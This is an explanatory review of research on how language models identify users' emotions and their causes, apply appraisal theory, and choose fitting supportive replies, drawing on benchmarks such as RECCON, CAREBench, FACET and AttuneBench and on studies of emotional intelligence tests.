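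Poria, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Recognizing Emotion Cause in Conversations*, made finding the cause of an emotion a research task and built a dataset for it, RECCON. They distinguish the evidence for an emotion from its cause. When a reviewer writes that they hate a phone's touchscreen because it freezes, the word "hate" is the evidence and the freezing is the cause. Their annotators marked the passages that explained each emotional utterance in 1,122 dialogues from DailyDialog and IEMOCAP.

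The cause was in the utterance itself in 43% of cases. In 31% it was something the other speaker had said or felt, in 10% it was a mood the speaker had carried over from earlier turns, and in 11% it was a combination of these last two. The remaining 5% had no stated cause, as when someone says they are terrified and only later reveals that a stranger is following them. When a user talks to a chatbot, the other speaker is the model, so a user who turns curt after reading a draft may be reacting to the draft.

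The best early model scored an F1 of 66 at identifying causal utterances in the DailyDialog portion of RECCON, but only 41 in the IEMOCAP portion, where conversations are longer and causes are further away. Two human annotators compared in a similar way scored 82 against each other. The experiments left out the hardest cases, utterances whose only cause was unstated. About 70% of the emotional utterances in the dataset are happy, so it is a limited test of whether models can identify why people are upset.

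Later work usually asks models to find emotional utterances and their causes together. *Generation or Judgement?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of posing this task to the same language models. In one, the model reads the dialogue and lists every emotion with its causes. In another, it answers a separate yes-or-no question about whether one utterance caused the emotion in another, for each pair of utterances. With a small Llama model and nearby utterances as the candidates, the separate questions raised F1 from 57.3 to 62.1 on ECF, from 39.0 to 57.5 on ConvECPE and from 56.5 to 58.9 on RECCON.

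In a further experiment, the model recognised 92.7–98.1% of the true pairs when asked about them one at a time. Feng and colleagues infer that the model can recognise causes but has trouble finding and listing all of them. This seems right, but the high figures count only the true pairs, so a model that answers "yes" too readily would also score high while accepting many false ones. When the researchers let any utterance in a ConvECPE dialogue be a candidate, the model found 79% of the true pairs by this method, but two-thirds of the pairs it accepted were wrong, because it often mistook something a speaker had merely mentioned for a cause.

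Causes are harder to find when they are far from the emotion or when there are several. When a model listed all the pairs at once, the share it found was 13 to 46 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset, if the cause was more than four utterances away. When an emotion had three or more causes, the model found the complete set only 8% of the time, and asking about each possible cause separately raised this to just 23%. Nobody asks those separate questions in an ordinary chat, so the lower scores for unprompted listing are a better guide to how a chatbot will do.

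Newer and larger models have improved the results only modestly. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *Agent-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction*, trained models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on this task. The versions with 27 and 31 billion parameters reached an F1 of about 67 on the English ECF dataset and 50 on the Chinese MEC4 dataset, while versions with about 4 billion parameters scored 61–62 and 46–47. The models received the full dialogue, including any explanation that came after the emotion.

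Some newer tests do include unstated causes. One task in *The ICASSP 2026 HumDial Challenge* (2026), a competition for spoken dialogue systems, uses conversations of three to five turns in which an unstated cause changes the speaker's emotion. But one language model writes the scripts and another judges the answers, so the causes may be ones that language models can easily come up with.

### How one error leads to another

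If a model thinks the promotion caused the user's present mood, it will read the third message as modest pride, congratulate the user and thank the whole family in the draft. Each step makes sense given the one before, but the reply is still wrong. A model can also get the feeling right and the cause wrong. It might notice that the user is unhappy, blame nerves about the new job and reassure them that they will do well, which would be kind but unrelated to the sister.

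Under the carry-over rule, such an error of 0.5 at one turn shrinks to 0.3, then 0.18, then about 0.11 if every later reading is correct. But later readings may also be wrong, because the model's own reply affects what the user writes next. After a cheerful draft, many people would just write "Thanks". A model that took this as a sign of contentment would treat its mistaken reading as confirmed.

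*EmoTrace* (2026) measures how quickly systems recover from errors in emotional support conversations. The EmoTrace system took 1.4 turns to recover from an error about the user's emotion, while two comparison systems took 2.3 and 2.8. Errors in choosing a support strategy lasted longer, at 1.8 turns for EmoTrace and 2.9 and 3.4 for the comparison systems. The rate at which emotion errors spread to later steps fell from 42% to 31% with EmoTrace.

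Whether the model recovers from a mistake depends partly on how much the user reveals in the next message. A user who replies "Thanks" to a cheerful draft gives the model almost nothing to correct itself with. If it had written a plain draft and asked whom the user wanted to thank, the user might well have mentioned the sister again.

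## How does an appraisal of the situation lead to a fitting reply?

A model can trace the user's hurt to the sister's silence without identifying what the silence means to the user. They might think she is snubbing them, that they offended her, or that the two have drifted apart. A good friend would answer each of these differently. Appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories about how people's evaluations of events produce their emotions, helps explain why.

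### From an event to an emotion

Richard Lazarus, one of the theory's founders, separated the question of what is at stake for a person (primary appraisal) from the question of what they can do about it (secondary appraisal). An exam frightens a student who needs the grade and feels unprepared, but not one who doesn't care about the result. *Emotionally Aligned?* (Hota, Zhang and Jokinen) gives the example of two sports fans whose teams meet in a final. The same result makes one sad and the other happy because they wanted different things.

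In 1985 Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and answer a list of questions about each one. The answers varied along six dimensions: how pleasant the situation was, how much effort it called for, how much attention it drew, how certain the person felt about it, whether they or someone else was responsible, and whether circumstances were in control. These dimensions separate fear from anger, which Russell's circle puts side by side. An angry person usually blames somebody and feels sure of what happened, while a frightened person doesn't know what will happen next.

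In Klaus Scherer's model, a person checks in sequence whether an event is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it matters to their goals, whether it helps or hinders them, and whether they can cope. New information can change the result of any check, and the emotion changes with it. Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins instead sorted 22 types of emotion by whether the person is evaluating an event, someone's action or an object. In their account, anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of whoever caused it.

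Changing a single evaluation can therefore change the emotion. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a break-up. People who think they caused it may feel guilt, those who think it unfair may feel anger, and those who have escaped a bad relationship may feel relief. Tak and Gratch (2024) explain in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* that a setback tends to make people angry if they think they have some control over it, and sad if they feel powerless.

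These rules are only rough. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) wrote scenarios in which theory predicted a particular emotion, then asked people what the character would feel. In the scenarios about safety and surprise, the theory's prediction matched the majority's choice only 41% of the time, although individual participants agreed with the majority 69% of the time. People evidently shared an understanding of these situations that the theory's simple table of two evaluations did not capture.

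### What the silence might mean

The promotion is easy to appraise. It is pleasant and serves the user's goals, and the user probably feels responsible for it, so pride is likely. The sister's silence is harder to appraise. The user would hardly have mentioned it if it didn't matter to them, but the messages fit at least four appraisals.

| | "She is snubbing me" | "I let her down" | "We have drifted apart" | "Something may be wrong" |
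|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The sister | The user | Nobody in particular | Unknown |
| How certain the user is | Fairly sure | Fairly sure | Fairly sure | Unsure |
| What the user can do | Confront her | Apologise | Very little | Ring and check |
| Likely emotion | Anger | Guilt | Sadness | Worry |

The event and its importance are the same in every column. The columns differ in responsibility, certainty and control, and the user has said nothing about any of these. The user could say "Anyway, it's fine" in any of the four cases, or in a fifth where they really don't mind.

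### How well models appraise

Older models already appraised the broad outlines of a situation well. Zhan's *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems* describes a dataset of 241 Reddit posts about the pandemic. Annotators rated each writer's view of events on 24 dimensions and gave reasons. The 2023 ChatGPT model performed about as well as laypeople. Gandhi and colleagues put 1,280 questions to 567 people and three models. Each question described most of a situation, such as a student's hopes, her influence over the admissions decision and the result, and left one piece to infer. In the scenarios about goals and control, when the missing piece was the emotion, individual people agreed with the majority 64% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 62% of the time.

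EmotionBench, from 2024, had less encouraging results, but it tested something different. In *Apathetic or Empathetic?*, Huang, Lam and colleagues asked seven models and 1,266 people to imagine themselves in unpleasant situations, drawn from a collection of 428, and to rate their own feelings before and after. The models mostly reported feeling worse, as people did, but the size of the change often differed from people's. On a scale from 10 to 50, GPT-4's ratings of negative feelings rose by 22 points and people's by 10. In one jealousy scenario, where an acquaintance buys the same item for much less, people reported more negative feelings and the models reported fewer.

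Huang and colleagues also concluded that models cannot connect similar situations. In one test, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo imagine classmates who contradict everything it says, then gave it an aggression questionnaire that included a statement about sometimes being unable to resist hitting people. They expected the imagined anger to raise its scores. Of eight such questionnaires, only the one on depression showed a significant change. This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. They tested only one model, which is now long superseded, and gave the human participants only the simpler rating of feelings, so it is unknown whether people's scores would have changed. Many of the statements also concern lasting habits, which a single annoying situation shouldn't change.

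Hota and colleagues later compared models with 106 people on 11 short stories. For seven basic emotions such as joy, fear and shame, the four models' ratings of intensity accounted for 60–68% of the variation in people's ratings. But when the models had to choose between anxiety, despair, irritation and rage, GPT-4o's choices accounted for none of the variation in people's choices, GPT-4.5's for 7%, and those of Phi-4, a small model, for 55%. This part used only four stories, so one misreading can change a score a great deal and the ranking of the models means little. The general drop from the first task to the second is more believable, since the four emotions in the second differ mainly in certainty, control and blame.

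*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports similar results. All the models tested could connect emotions with whether events had helped or hindered someone's goals, but they did poorly at connecting emotions with who was accountable. Llama 3's ratings of accountability did not differ reliably between emotions.

The most informative recent test, *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026), compares models' answers with those of the people who had the emotion. It uses 1,000 accounts of real events from people in the United States and Britain. The writers explained how they saw the event, rated it on 22 items and marked what they had felt. For half of the accounts, five strangers read the story and tried to give the writer's answers, and six models did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 came slightly closer to the writers' ratings than the strangers did, with errors of 0.357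 and 0.365 against 0.389. They were also better than the strangers at naming the writers' negative emotions. On one main measure, however, every model was worse than the strangers at naming positive emotions, and the models tended to miss hope and gratitude.

The models did best on relevance and worst on accountability, control and certainty, the three rows where the columns in the table above differ. They are more reliable at detecting that the silence matters than at interpreting what it means.

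Sun and colleagues then gave the models the writer's own explanation of the event, and every model estimated the ratings more accurately. When they added an explanation that the model had generated itself, most models did worse, and GPT-5.2's score for naming negative emotions fell by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The generated explanations tended to use exaggerated emotional language. A model that generates a dramatic explanation of the sister's silence may therefore be less accurate than one that simply reads the messages. EmoLLM, which trains a model to build an appraisal graph before it replies, is one attempt to improve this kind of reasoning, though a simpler remedy is to ask the user.

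### The average person or this one?

Two people in the same situation can appraise it differently, so a model may describe the typical reaction correctly and still misread the user. Tak and Gratch found that GPT-4's answers matched observers' judgments of a writer's emotions more closely than they matched the writer's own report. With made-up stories about typical situations, its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.75 or above on nine of ten dimensions. They concluded that the model judged emotions as an average observer would, which is more suitable for storytelling than for therapy.

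In CAREBench, the best models predicted the writers' own ratings slightly better than individual strangers did. This seems to contradict the point above, but such a small lead doesn't show that a model has understood a particular writer. The measure of error squares each miss, so large misses count heavily and cautious guesses score well. If the writers' ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, answering 3 every time would give a typical error of √2 ≈ 1.41 points. Divided by the scale's four-point range, that is 0.35, about the same as the best models' error. The comparison is rough because the real ratings were not perfectly even.

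Stronger evidence comes from *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), since revised to cover models from 2026. Its benchmark has 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions. Seventy-two Americans and eight models were asked to imagine themselves in the scenarios and answer Smith and Ellsworth's questions. The models' ratings varied much less between cases of the same emotion than people's did. A simple classifier could identify a scenario's emotion from a model's ratings with a score of 0.63–0.80, where 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.26 with people's ratings. Some of that gap may be noise, since each scenario had fewer than four human raters on average, but a gap remained after checks for this. Newer models were no closer to people in this respect, and GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash showed the least variation within an emotion.

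A model that classifies the user with the silent sister as hurt may wrongly infer everything that usually comes with hurt, including someone to blame.

Models are also poor at predicting where people will differ. Sun and colleagues asked four open models which of the 22 items would divide the strangers most. Without extra information, the models picked the right item about 3–5% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. So the evidence suggests that models predict the average appraisal better than a particular person's, and that they fail to identify when the average is a bad guide.

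### What makes a reply fit

An appraisal is useful to a chatbot because it narrows down what would help. The following rules are inferences from the theory and ordinary tact, and they have much less research support than the theory itself.

Acknowledging a feeling is fitting when the user has expressed it and can do little about its cause. If the user had written that they were sad about growing apart from their sister, a sentence recognising their sadness would probably be better than a plan. Acknowledgement goes wrong when the model names a feeling the user hasn't mentioned and may not have.

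Asking the user a question makes sense when the appraisal is unclear and the answer would change the reply. It gives the model the person's own account, which was the information that helped most in the CAREBench experiment. But answering takes some effort, and the question can feel intrusive if the user has just closed the subject.

Reframing, which psychologists call reappraisal, means offering another way to see an event. It suits someone whose distress rests on a doubtful or one-sided evaluation. If a user is certain they were snubbed, "She might not have seen your message" may help, but "She's definitely just busy" presents a guess as fact. Models can be good at reappraisal with guidance. In one experiment Zhan describes, psychologists wrote principles for changing six kinds of appraisal, and models following them produced reappraisals that practising psychologists rated above human-written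 ones. A later system that generated its own principles for each case did about as well as one using principles written by professionals. But the task assumed that reappraisal was the right response, and judging whether it is right is often harder than producing it.

Advice suits someone who has some control over the problem and wants to use it. Suggesting an apology makes sense if the user knows they offended their sister, but not if nobody did anything wrong. Leaving the matter alone suits someone who has moved on, or wants to, and has asked for something else. This option is easy to overlook because the reply shows no visible empathy.

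### The same few comforting moves

Chatbots vary their choice among these options less than people do. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, divided supportive writing into ten tactics, including validating feelings, paraphrasing, questioning, reappraising and giving advice. They first labelled these tactics by hand in 290 human and 303 model replies to 101 Reddit posts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 paraphrased the poster in 97–100% of replies and gave advice in 89–99%, but asked questions in only 1–11%.

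The replies also followed a predictable order: sometimes an expression of sympathy, then paraphrase alternating with validation, then advice and information, and finally a return to reassurance. This template fitted 83–90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. When Gueorguieva and colleagues applied it to three newer models' replies to 1,000 other posts, it fitted 60–83% of the models' replies but only 6% of popular replies by Reddit users. Of those users, 68% shared something from their own lives.

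The habit was weaker in the second set, where the share of replies with advice fell to 55–81%. None of these models is current, and the researchers asked for replies of about 150 words to long posts, which encourages complete short essays. In the first set, raters also scored the models' replies higher for empathy (4.1–4.2) than the human ones (3.7).

A template that works well in one reply can work badly when used for every reply. People who post to a support forum are asking for comfort, so paraphrase and validation are often reasonable there. The user with the announcement asked for a draft, so three paragraphs of comfort wouldn't be what they requested. In a long conversation, the fifth "that makes complete sense" probably also means less than the first, though this can't be tested with single replies. Zhan proposes a chatbot that takes account of the tactics it has already used before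 choosing the next one.

### Two replies to the third message

Suppose a model follows the template when the user writes, "Anyway, it's fine. Can you help me write the announcement?" It might reply:

> I'm so sorry your sister hasn't called. It's understandable to feel hurt, and she may be struggling with some jealousy. You could tell her honestly how you feel. You deserve to be celebrated! Here's your announcement: "I'm thrilled to share that I've been promoted! Thank you to my wonderful family for celebrating with me."

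Another model might reply:

> Here's a draft: "I'm happy to share that I've been promoted. Thank you to the colleagues who helped me get here. I'm looking forward to starting." Is there anyone you'd like to thank by name? I hope you hear from your sister soon.

Many raters would probably call the longer reply more empathic because it names a feeling, validates it and encourages the user. But it assumes that the sister is at fault, which is only one column of the table, and suggests she is jealous, which nobody in the conversation knows. If the user had forgotten her birthday, following the advice to tell her how the user feels could make things worse. If she were ill, the remark about jealousy would be cruel. The draft also thanks the family for something that at least one member hasn't done.

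The shorter reply fits better because it is acceptable under every appraisal. Whether the user is angry, guilty, sad, worried or doesn't mind, they can accept the last sentence or ignore it. The reply also stays within the information the model has. The question about names is an ordinary editing question that also lets the user decide whether the sister belongs in the announcement and makes it easy to return to the subject if they want to. Most importantly, the user gets a usable draft straight away.

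If the user had instead written, "It's fine, I'm used to nobody caring what happens to me", a cheerful draft with a passing remark would be much too light. The model should then put the announcement aside for a moment and ask about that comment.

### How people receive such replies

People generally rate comforting messages written by models above those written by other people. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite two reviews, one in which all 19 measured effects favoured AI and another in which 13 of 15 studies did. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that outside raters preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders, and even when they knew which replies came from AI.

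However, people rate a reply lower when they are told that a machine wrote it, even though the wording of AI replies raises ratings, according to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research. The label seems to matter more for some kinds of empathy than for others. In an experiment summarised by Harvard D3, a university research institute, participants rated messages that showed understanding almost the same whether they thought a person or an AI had written them. They rated messages that expressed shared feeling or care higher when they believed the writer was human. This is a practical reason for a chatbot to show that it has followed the story and to say little about its own sympathy.

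People can also rate AI replies highly without wanting to turn to a machine. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to each situation, always told them truthfully which had written the reply, and then asked them to rate it. ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the first and fourth studies, and the third took its replies from earlier research.

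| Study | Participants | Situations | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Imagined | Research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | Research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults | Their own | Online participants | 58% | 0.26 |

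The ratings in the table measure overall quality in the first study and empathy in the others. AI replies also made people feel more heard in the last three studies, and participants thought more effort had gone into those replies.

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans is consistent but modest, since 50% would mean no preference, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies mostly chose AI. AI's lead in ratings was also much smaller when the human writers were good. Because participants saw a reply only from the source they had chosen, the ratings compare replies to different situations. People may have picked AI for problems they expected it to handle well.

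There may not be much of a paradox, because people can want something from another person that isn't in the text, such as knowing that somebody made the effort to write. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about the research, Cameron suggests that people might accept a less skilful reply from a friend who knows them. Wenger adds that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. Every human writer in these studies was a stranger, so the studies could not test the choice between a chatbot and a friend.

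These studies have a more basic limit as evidence about fit, because the participants read or wrote out the whole situation and knew that an empathic reply was coming. The responder never had to find a hidden emotion or decide whether to mention it. The high ratings show that models can write comfort that people like when they ask for it, but not that a model would know when to write the short reply about the announcement. AttuneBench found that some models rank replies in the opposite order to people's preferences, which is a reason to doubt that they would know.

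### Who decides what is fitting?

The standards in this research come from a small part of the world. Sun and colleagues used accounts from only two English-speaking countries, and *Too Categorical to be Human* compared its models with Americans. People elsewhere may appraise the same event differently. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* reports that people from different regions rated the same situations differently, and that agreement was much higher within some regional groups than within others. A sister who doesn't ring about a promotion has committed a serious slight in some families, but if nobody in the family rings about such things, a chatbot that offered sympathy would be inventing a problem. Some users would also find any remark about their family too personal.

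Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell a model where the user comes from. In *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models*, details of personality and background brought a small Qwen model's ratings closer to the spread of human answers. Sun and colleagues found that similar profiles helped some models and hurt others. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, assigning models a nationality barely changed the structure of their ratings. Assigning them a personality made the ratings more varied, but the personalities that helped most also moved the ratings further from what people in general answered. A profile can also become a stereotype, since people from the same country disagree with each other.

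Letting other groups decide what counts as a fitting reply also has problems. Psychologists know which reappraisals tend to help, but they don't know the particular user. A majority of raters can identify the reply most people like, but this favors formulaic replies. Developers have to set some limits, because a user in danger may not want the reply that would protect them, but they have no special knowledge of what a sister's silence means in a particular user's family.

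In everyday conversations, the model should defer to the user about how they appraise their situation. They know this best, and they can usually correct a reply that misjudges it. This works only if the model makes correction easy, by keeping its guesses tentative and its remarks about feelings short, and then acts on the correction. If the user answers, "Please leave my sister out of this", the model should stop mentioning her, even if it still estimates that they are hurt.

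## Do good scores on emotional intelligence tests carry over to conversation?

Language models do very well on the tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, while the people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%. All six models are now out of date, and current ones would probably do at least as well. These scores are the strongest evidence that models have the knowledge needed for emotional intelligence. The evidence on whether they use that knowledge in conversation is messier.

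### What the tests measure

Every item describes a situation and offers a short list of answers. In one, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers decide whether Alfonso will most likely feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague tells you he is losing his job and starts to cry, ten minutes before you have a meeting. The options include listening until he calms down and risking being late, cancelling the meeting and taking him for coffee, and telling him the meeting is extremely important.

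| Test | Items | Task | Source of the answer key | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | 42 | Match a situation with the emotion it causes | Appraisal theory | 200 Australian undergraduates |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | 20 | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 180 online workers |
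| Situational Test of Emotion Management | 44 | Choose the most effective action for someone in difficulty | Experts | 112 Australian undergraduates |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Regulation | 28 | Choose two of four ways to think about a setback of one's own | Research on helpful and harmful coping | Students and university staff |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, Management | 20 | Choose how to treat an upset colleague or client | Conflict management theory | Students and university staff |

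Random guessing would earn about 27% on average, so people's 56% is well above chance. That score may still understate what they know. Most of the answer keys come from psychological theory, which can differ from what most people say, as Gandhi and colleagues found. People can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with a theory, while a model whose training text included psychology textbooks has an advantage. The comparison groups were also mostly students and online workers, so the models have not been shown to beat counsellors or close friends.

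More basically, the models may have seen the questions before, since anyone can download the items of three of the five tests. Schlegel and colleagues have some evidence that memory doesn't fully explain the scores. After ChatGPT-4 had taken the tests and received the correct answers to the items it got wrong, they asked it to write new items with an answer key. It produced 105 new scenarios, and people who compared them with the originals found no close match for 88%. Another 467 people took both versions. The new tests were as hard as the old ones, and scores on the two correlated at 0.46.

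In the University of Geneva's press release, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do*, Schlegel calls the new tests "as reliable, clear and realistic" as the originals. The differences reported in the paper were small, but the new tests fell short of statistical equivalence on all three measures.

Schlegel and colleagues conclude that models can give answers consistent with accurate knowledge of human emotions and how to regulate them. This seems right, but it is a narrower claim than that models are emotionally intelligent in conversation. A multiple-choice item makes it obvious that an emotion matters and lists the possible readings. When a user writes "Anyway, it's fine. Can you help me write the announcement?", the model has to notice that an emotion might matter and come up with the possible readings itself.

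### EmoBench and EQ-Bench

Researchers have been writing emotional intelligence tests for language models since at least 2023. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can identify complex emotions and their causes, and whether they can choose the most effective solution to an emotional dilemma. The second part is closer to conversation, but the model still picks a solution from a list.

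In *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), models read a dialogue and predicted how intensely a character would feel various emotions. Their scores on its 60 questions correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. This means that scores on one test accounted for about 94% of the variance in scores on the other.

Paech suggests that both tests capture aspects of broad intelligence. Lubrano and colleagues take the same correlation as a reason to doubt that EQ-Bench isolates emotional intelligence. Critics of ability tests for people make much the same complaint about those tests' overlap with IQ. However, a correlation across models is weak evidence that two tests measure the same skill. If some models are much stronger than others at almost everything, almost any two language tests will rank them similarly, even if the tests require different skills.

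Later versions of EQ-Bench moved towards conversation. In the third, models act out difficult situations, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares their responses. The EQ-Bench website lists eight criteria, including depth of insight and whether the response validates or challenges the other person as the scene requires. It also displays scores for warmth and compliance but sensibly leaves them out of the ranking. According to LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench*, there are 45 scenarios, most of which use prewritten prompts over three turns. In those, a model that badly misreads the first message receives the same second message as one that understood it, so the test can't show how a real person would have reacted to the mistake.

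### The same models on questions and in dialogue

Lv and colleagues built the FACET benchmark to test knowledge and conversation in the same nine models. It has 480 items, each in Chinese and English, and 300 of them have a fixed answer. On these, the model must name an openly expressed or hidden emotion, predict how somebody will feel, choose the best way out of a social dilemma, or grade the severity of a suicide risk.

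In the remaining items, a user describes a problem and the model writes a reply. A judge compares replies from two models on one of five criteria: matching the user's tone, conveying understanding, helping the user explore a feeling, helping them cope, and sounding natural. The results are converted into Elo ratings, which were invented to rank chess players.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese (%) | Dialogue rating, Chinese | Accuracy, English (%) | Dialogue rating, English | Hidden emotion, English (%) |
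|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3 | 1087.9 | 57.4 | 1040.6 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0 | 824.9 | 53.8 | 949.2 | 31.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6 | 994.5 | 53.4 | 1078.7 | 33.3 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5 | 975.5 | 47.1 | 1089.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.9 | 1054.4 | 44.0 | 1164.1 | 25.8 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2 | 1251.7 | 49.7 | 1079.6 | 30.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8 | 1213.8 | 46.9 | 1262.9 | 23.3 |
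| Qwen3 235B | 47.1 | 995.8 | 39.8 | 891.4 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7 | 996.7 | 43.7 | 1149.8 | 24.7 |

Only the difference between two Elo ratings has a meaning. In the standard formula, the chance that model A beats model B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

In Chinese, Kimi K2 is rated 388.9 points above GPT-5, which gives a predicted win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.97)), or about 90%. Kimi K2 won 88.5% of their Chinese comparisons, leaving out draws. In English, the formula predicts 86%, but Kimi K2 won 98.6%. The formula is only approximate here because Lv and colleagues calculated the ratings with TrueSkill, a related system, and gave more credit for decisive wins.

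A model's accuracy on the test questions is almost no help in predicting its dialogue rating. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.3 in both languages, which can't be distinguished from zero with only nine models. GPT-5 is the most striking case, scoring near the top on the questions but last in Chinese dialogue.

The separate criteria help to explain why. In English, GPT-5 came second of the nine models at helping users cope but last at matching their tone and at sounding natural. In one example, a woman has taken the day off to cook an anniversary dinner. Her husband arrives late without a gift, although he had recently reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply mentioned the contrast between the birthday he remembered and the anniversary he forgot. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.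 This advice may well have been useful, but it left out the contrast that made the evening so painful.

### How hard is hidden emotion?

No model scored above 38.33% on hidden emotion in English. In a typical item from Lv and colleagues, Mary finds out that her husband deleted his messages with an ex-girlfriend. When he denies it, she remarks on how well he and his ex are getting on and asks whether she should leave them to it. The expected answer is dissatisfaction or anger. Models often mistook this restrained resistance for passive hurt, which would lead a chatbot to comfort someone who was annoyed.

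The low scores also reflect strict marking. Models had to choose from 62 labels, including annoyance, irritability, dissatisfaction, resentment and anger, and got no credit for choosing a closely related one. Random guessing would be right less than 2% of the time on items with one answer, so 38% is far better than chance. Without scores from ordinary people on the same items, we can't tell whether 38% is a poor result.

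Translation may be part of the problem too. On the same items, GPT-5 recognised 57.6% of hidden emotions in Chinese and 31.9% in English. Lv and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back, but they had chosen the 62 labels partly for their relevance to Chinese, and a few, such as "sentiment" and "being moved", are awkward English names for feelings. Still, every model did worse on hidden emotions than on openly expressed ones in both languages, so the difficulty is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

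### Who judged the dialogues?

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models tested, judged all of these replies, and no distressed users rated them. To choose a judge, Lv and colleagues compared seven models with three psychology experts on 75 questions. GPT-5 agreed with the experts most closely overall (kappa of 0.665, against 0.641 for Gemini). They chose Gemini because its agreement was steadier across the five criteria, and especially because it agreed more closely with the experts on naturalness (0.570, against 0.429 for GPT-5).

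Gemini judged each pair in both orders, without seeing the models' names. A judge can prefer writing that resembles its own even when the names are hidden, but Gemini came only third in Chinese and seventh in English, so it showed no obvious bias towards itself. Its preferences could still have affected how it ranked the others.

The instructions to the judge probably mattered more. The judge penalised English replies of more than 300 words and treated numbered lists and formal phrasing as unnatural. These are reasonable standards for comforting someone, but a model that writes long, structured answers by default will score badly however well it understands the user. Some of the standards are also debatable. When a user described hiding under the covers while their parents argued about divorce, Gemini offered "a tight hug", and Lv and colleagues praise the reply for sounding like a close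 friend. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages quite similar replies, since a chatbot can't hug anyone.

Most of FACET's dialogues also consist of one message and one reply. The benchmark therefore compares answering questions about emotion with writing one good comforting paragraph, which is still quite different from holding a conversation.

### People who labelled their own conversations

Lubrano and colleagues built AttuneBench from 200 conversations that eleven adults in the United States held with chatbots on randomly assigned topics such as debt, siblings and break-ups. The participants could mark any turn with one or more of 20 emotion words and say how strong the feeling was. Afterwards they answered yes-or-no questions about every turn, covering what the chatbot had done and what they would have wanted it to do. They also read an alternative to the chatbot's reply, wrote their own ideal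 reply, and said which of the three they preferred.

Eleven newer models then read the conversations one turn at a time, without seeing what came next, and predicted the participants' answers. An important advantage of this approach, as *Introducing AttuneBench* explains, is that the answers come from the only people who know what the participants felt and what kind of reply they wanted: the participants themselves. The main drawback is that the participants never talked to the models being tested. Those models also drafted replies, but another language model graded them, and Lubrano and colleagues treat the grades as supplementary.

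On exact emotion words, ten of the eleven models had an F1 between 0.133 and 0.141, where 1 is perfect, and the other scored 0.106. They found only 16–25% of the words that participants had chosen. The partial-credit score for near misses places each word on scales of valence and arousal, measures the distance between the guess and the right answer, and compares that with the largest distance between any two of the 20 words:

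credit = 1 − distance / largest distance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "nervous" has a valence of 0.2 and an arousal of 0.8, "jittery" is at 0.3 and 0.8, "proud" is at 0.9 and 0.6, and the largest distance is 0.8. Guessing "jittery" for "nervous" is off by 0.1 and scores 1 − 0.1/0.8 ≈ 0.88. Guessing "proud" is off by about 0.73 and scores 0.09.

With partial credit, the models scored between 0.227 and 0.278. If most of their mistakes had been near-synonyms of the participants' labels, partial credit should have raised the scores much more. One likely reason it didn't is that labelling was partly optional, so a model also had to predict how many feelings a participant would record.

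The models differed more in predicting which replies people preferred. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, choosing the preferred reply in 64.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Lubrano and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each model's ranking of all three replies matched the person's. Tau is the number of pairs the model orders as the person did, minus the number it reverses, divided by the total number of pairs. A score of +1 means the same order and −1 means the exact opposite. Opus 4.7 scored +0.34. The five models that ordered replies against people's preferences had negative scores.

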